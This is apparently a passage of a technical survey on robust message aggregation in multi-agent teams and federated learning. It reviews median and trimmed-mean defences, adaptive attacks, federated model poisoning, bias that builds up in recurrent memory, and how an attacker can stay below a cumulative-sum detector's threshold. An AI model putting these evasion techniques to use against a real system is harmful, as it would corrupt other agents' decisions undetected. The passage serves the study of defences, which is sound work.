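The harm depends on how the policy behaves across the box. Suppose a car brakes whenever a score is above zero, where the score is either a single entry of the median or the sum of 64 entries, each weighted by +1/8 or −1/8. The table gives illustrative calculations of how often one corrupted sender in five can decide whether the car brakes. In the last column, each honest entry is the sum of a part shared by all teammates (standard deviation 1) and a private part (standard deviation 0.1).

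| Score depends on | Independent honest messages | Nearly identical honest messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 entry | 37.5% of steps | 2% |
| 64 entries | over 99.9% | 19% |

The fourth premise clearly fails for independent messages of 64 numbers, since the attacker can choose the action at almost every step. It is more plausible when honest messages are alike, because the attacker can then reverse only close decisions, and in some of those either action may be acceptable.

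*Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) tested attacks confined to such a box on simulated robot arms. The robot's policy repeatedly predicts a short sequence of future actions, so it usually has seven or eight predictions of each action by the time it acts. Jiang combined them with a median instead of the usual weighted average. In all 53,704 cases where fewer than half of the predictions were corrupted, the median stayed within the range of the clean ones. The average left that range in 81–93% of those cases.

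Jiang then replaced the corrupted predictions with whatever values moved the median farthest. In at least 95.5% of trials, the robot still put a can in a bin, compared with 100% without an attack. On a harder task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, success fell from 98% to about 84%. But the largest shift isn't necessarily the most harmful. When the attack pushed in the same direction at successive steps, success on the harder task fell as low as 65%.

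This case favours the median because all the predictions concern the same action, so the clean ones tend to be similar, and because the median is used directly as the robot's command. A teammate's message, by contrast, passes through a policy that may switch from gas to brake.

### Gradient attacks that stall on a median

A common way to look for a harmful message is to start from an ordinary one and adjust it step by step along the gradient of the policy's output. This works poorly against a median, as does training through one, because in each coordinate only the message that supplies the middle value gets a gradient.

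Suppose the search starts from the corrupted sender's honest message. With five independent messages, this message supplies the median in about a fifth of the coordinates, or 13 of 64. The search can push the median to the edge of the box in those coordinates, but it never moves the other 51. In the braking example, the attack shifts the score by 0.8 on average, when a shift of 2.4 was possible. A tester who relied on this attack would conclude that the median is three times as strong as it is.

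The tester can solve this by searching over the aggregate instead of the message. The policy usually has a useful gradient with respect to the aggregate, and the box gives the range of possible aggregates. The attacker can also learn by trial and error, which doesn't require a gradient through the aggregator. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* uses reinforcement learning to train attackers that minimize the victim's reward. Against these attackers, undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that never communicated. Agents using AME, which takes a vote or a median over actions, earned about as much reward with one or two corrupted senders as with none.

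A poorly tuned attack can also make a defence that doesn't use a median look good. Jiang tested a defence that retrains the robot's image encoder to ignore a misleading patch in the camera's view. Against a published attack, it recovered 44% of the success rate lost to the attack. When Jiang used larger steps to optimize the patch, the defence recovered only 7%.

### A check the receiver can run

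The receiver can also use the box without identifying which messages are honest. Let $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(5)}$ be the received values in one coordinate. Replacing any one value can't move the median below $v_{(2)}$ or above $v_{(4)}$. If the policy chooses the same action for every vector that lies within these limits in every coordinate, no single sender could have changed the action.

If at most one sender is corrupted and the check passes, the receiver takes the same action it would have taken if that sender had been honest. That action may still be bad, since the median might have discarded an honest scout's warning.

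For $f$ corrupted senders, the box's limits are $v_{(m-f)}$ and $v_{(m+f)}$. With $f = 2$ and five messages, these are the smallest and largest values received, so an attacker can make the box arbitrarily wide and make the check fail at will. The box is guaranteed to stay within the honest range only if $f$ is at most $(n-1)/4$. With five messages, the check is therefore useful against only one corrupted sender, although the median withstands two.

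The receiver can't try every vector in the box, and even the corners are too many, since a box in 64 dimensions has $2^{64}$ of them. For a weighted sum, it can calculate the highest and lowest score directly. For a neural network, it can pass the whole box through one layer at a time. If a layer computes $Wx + b$ and its input box has centre $c$ and half-widths $r$, the output lies in a box with

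$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r ,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The usual activation functions never decrease, so the receiver can apply them to the two ends of each interval. All this costs about as much as running the policy twice.

These bounds are safe but may be too wide. If two units in a layer always have equal values and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is zero, but the calculation treats the units as independent and returns an interval around zero. An exact check avoids this problem, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

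Even an exact check fails when the boxes are wide. With five honest, independent messages, $v_{(2)}$ and $v_{(4)}$ are 0.99 standard deviations apart on average. A braking score based on 64 entries can then move by about 4 in either direction, while the median's score has a standard deviation of only 0.54, so the check almost never passes. If the score depends on one entry, the check passes in 37.5% of steps. With the nearly identical messages from the table, the check passes in 69% of steps for 64 entries and 96% for one.

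The receiver can raise the pass rate from 69% to about 78% by using the fact that one sender supplies all the entries of a message. It makes a separate, smaller box for each of the five suspects and checks each box in turn, which takes five times as much computation.

When the check fails, the receiver needs a fallback, such as slowing down or relying on its own observation. A corrupted sender can also exploit this by sending extreme values, which widen the average interval from 0.99 to 1.33 standard deviations and force the team to fall back more often.

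AME's own check for discrete actions requires the winning action to get more votes than there are subsets containing a corrupted message. With nine messages taken two at a time and two corrupted senders, the action needs at least 16 of 36 votes, and the receiver has to run the policy 36 times. Passing guarantees that at least one pair of honest messages led to the chosen action. This is weaker than showing that the attacker could not have changed the action, but it is easier to satisfy.

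### Attacks on learned messages

Some of the most recent evidence on how messages affect a team's actions comes from Standen, Kim and Szabo, who study a white-box attacker that alters messages in transit. The attacker uses gradients to choose the victim, the messages and the steps at which to attack, and it can move each message by a distance of at most 1. One version pushes the victim towards the action that the victim rates worst.

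They tested it on five tasks. In one, three agents navigate to a landmark, and in two others, three predators hunt six prey. The remaining two are traffic junctions, a small one with up to five cars and a large one with up to 20 cars and four intersections. The penalty is 10 points for each collision, plus a small amount for time.

Some agents shared their full observations, while others used a learned code with only four possible messages, each a pair of numbers. The table shows Standen and colleagues' results for the version of the attack that aims at the worst action, applied at about half of the steps.

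| Task | Shared observations, reward before and after | Short discrete messages, reward before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 → 1.39 | 0.68 → 0.23 |
| Predator and prey, grid | 42.4 → 34.6 | 38.8 → 38.7 |
| Predator and prey, diagonal moves | 35.6 → 24.0 | 35.5 → 33.2 |
| Small traffic junction | −1.3 → −9.8 | −1.9 → −1.9 |
| Large traffic junction | −28.2 → −218.4 | −25.8 → −24.9 |

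At the large junction, the attack raised the average number of collisions from 0.14 to 18 when cars shared observations. With short messages, the reward barely changed, and the most damaging of the other attacks in that comparison lowered it only to −30.1. In navigation, however, the team with short messages lost more.

The short messages had an advantage in this test because their entries are all 1 or −1. Two valid messages are therefore at least 2 apart, and a change of at most 1 can't turn one into another. Standen and colleagues suggest that a receiver could replace any altered message with the nearest valid one, which would undo small changes. But a corrupted teammate can send the wrong valid message, and the experiment doesn't show how much harm that would do.

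At the large junction, one of the older attacks changed the victim's action at every step it attacked, but the reward only fell from −28.2 to −29.4. A car there can only stop or go, so every successful attack switches it to the other action. The difference between −29 and −218 must therefore come mainly from which cars the attacks chose and when they attacked them. A test that counts changed actions could miss this difference completely.

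Standen and colleagues report that the new attacks were the most effective in half of the 30 combinations of task, message type and attack rate, and that in those cases they improved on older attacks by an average of 42%. Standen and colleagues did not test any defence. The agents received each message as a separate input, so the results don't show how a median or trimmed mean would have performed.

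### How robust graph networks fared

Adaptive attacks on graph networks have been used to test a robust aggregator. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 defences and designed new attacks for seven of them. Most defences had been tested by their designers only with attacks made for an undefended network. Against the new attacks, robustness was about 40% lower on average, and almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network.

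One of the seven replaces the usual weighted mean with a soft median. It was still more robust than the ordinary network in some settings, but by less than its designers had reported. They had already run gradient attacks directly against it, but this first adaptive test overestimated its robustness.

To attack the soft median, Mujkanovic and colleagues switched off a filter that discards weak links while they searched for harmful changes, because the filter blocked useful gradients. They then tested those changes against the complete defence. They recommend doing the same for any part of a defence whose gradients are unstable or missing, and also trying attacks that need no gradients, such as testing every possible change to a single link.

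These attackers added and deleted links in a graph instead of rewriting messages. Deleting links was especially effective against the soft median. The same weakness could affect a team, because an attacker who jams honest messages raises the share of arriving messages that are corrupted.

### How robust federated rules fared

A few years earlier, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) had designed attacks against particular aggregation rules in federated learning, in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. In each round, the attacker works out whether training would raise or lower each parameter, then pushes that parameter the other way. Against the trimmed mean, the attacker does best by sending any value beyond the most extreme honest value on that side, which moves the aggregate to a corner of the box of values it can reach. They used the same attack against the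 median.

The table shows the share of handwritten digits that a neural network misclassified after training with 100 workers, 20 of them corrupted. An attacker with partial knowledge sees only the corrupted workers' own data and models. The Krum rule keeps the single vector closest to its neighbours.

| Rule | No attack | Random values | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
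| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 6% | 28% | 32% |

The random values, drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the workers' models, did almost no harm. Testing with random values alone would have made all three rules look safe. For the median and trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues found that pushing the parameters against the direction of training did much more harm than moving them as far as possible regardless of direction.

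*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) introduced stronger versions of these attacks, in which the attacker fixes a harmful direction and searches for the largest step in that direction that still gets past the aggregator. Depending on the dataset and aggregation rule, they reduced accuracy 1.5 to 60 times as much as earlier attacks had.

They also varied what the attacker knew. In one test on colour photographs, an attacker that knew the aggregation rule but not the honest gradients reduced accuracy by 45.6 percentage points. An attacker that knew neither reduced it by 44.5 points, so keeping the rule secret would have helped little. The attack from *A Little Is Enough* reduced accuracy by 30.0 points in the same test.

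Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own defence, which removes the updates that lie farthest along the direction of greatest variance, limited the worst loss on those photographs to 6.1 points, compared with 36.8 for earlier rules. They also designed an attack against this defence, and it was the most damaging one they found. Choudhary and colleagues later used their HIDRA attack to defeat practical versions of other defences that filter by variance. *PoisonedFL* (2024) criticizes earlier attacks for coordinating corrupted workers within a round but not across rounds.

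In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) questioned whether such attacks matter in practice. They note that an attacker would have to control about 250 million phones to corrupt 25% of the devices that use Google's phone keyboard. In their simulations of large networks, corrupting 1% of the devices reduced the accuracy of robust rules by less than one percentage point in most settings. This is reassuring for a company that trains a model on millions of phones, but not for a small team. If a receiver hears from five teammates, an attacker who corrupts one of them controls 20% of the messages, the same share as in the experiments by Fang and colleagues.

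## Small errors that build up in the receiver's memory

The fifth premise of the transfer argument is that errors do not build up from one step to the next. Many agents have a recurrent state, a vector that the policy network updates at every step and uses as its memory. A car can use it to remember another car that has gone out of view. But the memory also stores errors from the aggregated messages, and these add up if an attacker keeps pushing the aggregate in the same direction.

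### A memory that fades by 5% per step

Suppose one number $h$ in the receiver's memory follows

$$h_{t+1} = 0.95\,h_t + a_t ,$$

where $a_t$ is the median in one coordinate of the five-message example. The honest values are independent from step to step, and the corrupted sender always sends 1. The figures here are illustrative calculations for this model.

The median shifts by 0.263 on average and varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.54. The shift is only half the size of the noise, so it hardly matters at a single step. In memory, however, the shifts accumulate while the noise partly cancels:

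$$\text{bias} \to \frac{0.263}{1-0.95} \approx 5.3, \qquad \text{noise} \to \frac{0.54}{\sqrt{1-0.95^2}} \approx 1.7 .$$

| Steps under attack | Bias in memory | Noise in memory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Long run | 5.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Memory multiplies the ratio of bias to noise by about 6. The factor would be 14 if the memory faded by 1% per step, and only 1.7 if it faded by 50%. The attack also depends on the corrupted sender pushing in the same direction at every step. If the sender alternated between 1 and −1, the bias would eventually alternate between about 0.13 and −0.13.

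The median still keeps the long-run bias at or below 5.9, even when the corrupted values are huge. But against a steady corrupted value of 1, it does no better than a plain average, which ends up with a bias of 4, noise of 1.3 and the same bias-to-noise ratio of about 3.

### Gates, saturation and slowly changing messages

Honest messages are probably correlated from step to step, because an agent's surroundings change slowly. If the noise in the aggregate has a correlation of 0.9 between successive steps, it also accumulates in memory, and settles at about 6.2 instead of 1.7. The bias is still 5.3, which is now smaller than the ordinary variation in memory that the policy has learned to handle.

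In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of memory, the network computes at each step what fraction of the old state to keep. If it discards old content when something new happens, it discards the bias as well. But the fraction depends partly on the incoming aggregate, so a corrupted message might also make the memory last longer.

A GRU's state stays between −1 and 1, which limits the size of the bias but not necessarily its size relative to the noise. If the model above multiplied each aggregate by 0.05 before adding it, the bias would settle at 0.26 and the noise at 0.09, so the ratio would still be about 3.

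Saturation can also protect a memory. Without input, the state $h_{t+1} = \tanh(1.5\,h_t + a_t)$ settles at either −0.86 or 0.86. A constant input of $a_t = 0.03$ moves the lower state by only about 0.01, however long it lasts. A constant input above 0.21 eventually flips the state to the upper value, where it stays after the attack ends.

The model also leaves out the effect of the receiver's actions on its later observations. If a car brakes because of a biased memory, its observations at the next step will be different, which may correct the error or make it worse.

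Experiments with single agents, which exchange no messages, suggest that errors in trained memories can last. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) trained seven types of memory, including a GRU, on simple video games. In one version of each game, the current image contained everything the agent needed, so earlier images should have had no influence. But for every game and type of memory, images from throughout the episode influenced the agent's estimate of future reward. The researchers also showed that unfamiliar observations could contaminate the memory and alter the agent's behaviour much later.

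### Attacks coordinated over training rounds

In federated learning, the model acts as a memory because the server adds each new aggregate to it. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that small attacks can therefore do lasting harm to any algorithm that ignores who sent which gradient.

The proof is another two-worlds argument. In one world, all workers are honest, and each occasionally draws a large gradient that belongs in the average. In the other, honest workers never draw such gradients, but corrupted workers insert them at the same rate. However long training continues, the error remains at least of order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\delta$ is the corrupted share, $\sigma^2$ the variance of honest gradients and $\mu$ the curvature of the loss.

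A server that tracks senders can tell the two cases apart, because the inserted gradients always come from the same workers. A receiver that remembers only aggregates cannot do this, because the median is the same whoever sent each value, and the receiver's memory therefore has no record of which teammate caused the bias.

The theorem doesn't cover small teams, because for $t$ rounds it requires at least $4(1+\log t)$ corrupted workers, or 32 for 1,000 rounds. It also requires the same workers to be corrupted in every round. If the corrupted workers can change every round, the lower limit applies even to algorithms that track senders.

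Karimireddy and colleagues propose that each worker send a running average of its gradients, called worker momentum:

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\, m_i .$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, momentum averaging reduces the standard deviation of independent honest noise to 23% of its original value. A steady push of one original standard deviation keeps its size, so it ends up more than four of the reduced standard deviations from the honest mean. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves that momentum combined with a suitable robust rule makes the error go to zero as training continues. In its test of the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, all the robust rules lost considerable accuracy without momentum, but centred clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

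A receiver could average each teammate's messages in the same way before taking the median. In the fading-memory example, this would reduce the long-run bias from 5.3 to 1.4. But a scout's warning that lasts one step would shrink from 1 to 0.1 before it reached the median. Averaging also doesn't remove lasting differences between what teammates see.

### Attacking the remembered centre

In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) designed an attack against centred clipping's default centre, the previous round's aggregate. They first confirmed that the direction of successive pushes matters. In the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, successive pushes pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 without momentum and 0.999 with $\beta = 0.99$ (1 means the same direction). When the researchers reversed the push every other round, training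 with the trimmed mean converged normally.

Their own attack places the corrupted updates close to the previous aggregate instead of the current honest average. This keeps them within the clipping radius, so the server doesn't shorten them. Each update contains a small push at right angles to a target close to the previous aggregate. Momentum makes that target change slowly, so the pushes keep pointing in similar directions. Each push also shifts the next round's centre.

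They trained an image classifier with 25 clients, five of them corrupted. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, when the clients had similar data and used momentum with $\beta = 0.99$.

| Rule | Attack from *A Little Is Enough* | Attack near the previous aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping, $\tau = 1$ | 84.6 | 48.9 |
| Centred clipping, $\tau = 0.1$ | 80.1 | 64.8 |
| Geometric median | 72.3 | 52.6 |
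| Trimmed mean | 82.9 | 65.9 |

Momentum helps the attacker keep its direction, but it helped the defence more. Without momentum, centred clipping with $\tau = 1$ reached only 22.8% accuracy under the new attack. With $\beta = 0.99$ and one corrupted client, the same rule kept 85.1% accuracy.

Özfatura and colleagues respond by making the centre harder to predict. The server divides the clients into partly random groups, clips one group's average at a time, and moves the centre after each group. This greatly improved accuracy under their attack, but the defence weakens when several corrupted clients are in the same group. With groups of up to three, five teammates would form only two groups.

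A corrupted teammate that hears the same broadcasts as the receiver can calculate the previous aggregate and copy this attack. However, it can't move the centre away indefinitely if the honest messages keep the same average. In the five-message example with $\tau = 2$, an attacker who always sends a value 2 above the previous aggregate moves the centre to about 0.5, where the honest messages cancel the attacker's effect. The larger danger is again the policy's own memory, where a constant error of 0.5 would grow to 10 if the memory faded by 5% per step.

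### Steady pushes on a robot arm

In the September 2026 study of median ensembling, Jiang compared two attacks that shift the median of a robot's predictions while keeping it within the range of the clean predictions. The greedy attack moved the median as far as possible at each step, whatever the direction, while the steady attack moved it in the same direction at successive steps. The table shows success rates over 200 episodes.

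| Task | Corrupted predictions in each run of seven | Greedy attack | Steady attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a can in a bin | 2 | 97.5% | 96.0% |
| Putting a can in a bin | 3 | 95.5% | 88.0% |
| Fitting a nut on a peg | 3 | 83.5% | 65.0% |
| Fitting a nut on a peg | 4 | 84.0% | 76.0% |

The steady attack did more harm in every row, but the difference remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests only in the two rows with three corrupted predictions. The robot still succeeded in most episodes.

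This is evidence that a bounded attack does more harm when its direction stays steady, but the experiment didn't involve messages from teammates. All the predictions came from one policy that used only its two most recent observations, so the error built up in the arm's position and not in a learned memory. Jiang notes that the argument about the range of the median would also apply to several agents, but doesn't test it with more than one.

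No published experiment appears to have compared steady and greedy attacks on a communicating team with recurrent memory. Standen and colleagues come closest. They studied choosing when to attack, which they believe nobody had done for teams before. In their small traffic junction task, attacking at three quarters of the steps instead of one quarter lowered the reward from −3.2 to −18.3. But they designed each message change to affect the victim's next action, so the result doesn't show whether errors built up in memory.

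### Shorter memory and smaller updates

Resetting the memory every ten steps would limit the bias in the example to 2.1. Letting it fade by 20% per step instead of 5% would limit the bias to 1.3, about 1.5 times the noise. But the receiver would forget honest reports just as fast. After ten steps, a memory that fades by 5% per step still keeps 60% of a report, while one that fades by 20% keeps 11%, which is too little for a car that needs to remember a hidden vehicle for that long.

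The receiver can also limit how much messages change its memory at each step. If it clips each aggregate to between −0.1 and 0.1, the long-run bias falls from 5.3 to about 0.75. The noise also falls, to about 0.28, so the bias is still 2.6 times the noise. Clipping therefore helps mainly when the memory also contains the receiver's own observations, which it doesn't clip and which then outweigh the messages. But an urgent report that would have changed the memory by 1 now changes it by only 0.1 per step.

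Other fields use related limits. Malinovskii (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, clips differences between successive gradients and proves that training can then withstand attackers even when only some clients take part in each round. Ballotta and colleagues studied robots that keep pulling their values partway back to where they started, with a pull that weakens over time. A constant pull would limit an attacker permanently but would also prevent the robots from reaching agreement. Similarly, a receiver that keeps pulling its memory back to a fixed point loses old information.

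### Cumulative-sum tests

A cumulative-sum test looks for a bias that is too small to detect at any one step. Let $d_t$ be the difference between one sender's value and the average of the others. The receiver updates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + d_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold. The allowance $k$ makes the sum drift back to zero for an honest sender. A second sum detects negative bias.

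With $k = 0.5$ and a threshold of 10, the test detects the sender of constant 1s after about 20 steps. By then the bias in memory has reached 3.4, almost two thirds of its final value. An independent honest sender would trigger a false alarm about once in 21,000 steps. But five senders with 64 entries each require 640 such sums, which together would trigger one roughly every 33 steps. Raising the threshold to 18 restores the original rate but delays detection to about 36 steps.

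An attacker who knows the test can stay just below the allowance. One that always sends 0.4 is no more likely to trigger an alarm than an honest sender, but it shifts the median by 0.14 at each step and produces a long-run bias of 2.8. Lowering $k$ would limit this attack but slow the test down or cause more false alarms.

The test also assumes that honest teammates differ only by chance. A scout at the edge of the map may differ from the others in the same way for hundreds of steps, and the test would flag it. The receiver must also decide how long to exclude a flagged sender. Karimireddy and colleagues describe the same difficulty with an earlier training method. It either removes suspects permanently, which carries a high risk, or clears its list of suspects at regular intervals, which are hard to choose.

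Comparing senders becomes less useful if the bias spreads. Jiang proves that when every input shifts by the same amount, no test based on disagreement between inputs can detect the shift, and the median moves by the full amount. In a team whose agents compute their messages partly from memory, one corrupted sender could bias several honest teammates in the same direction. Their later messages would agree with one another and with the corrupted sender's false messages.
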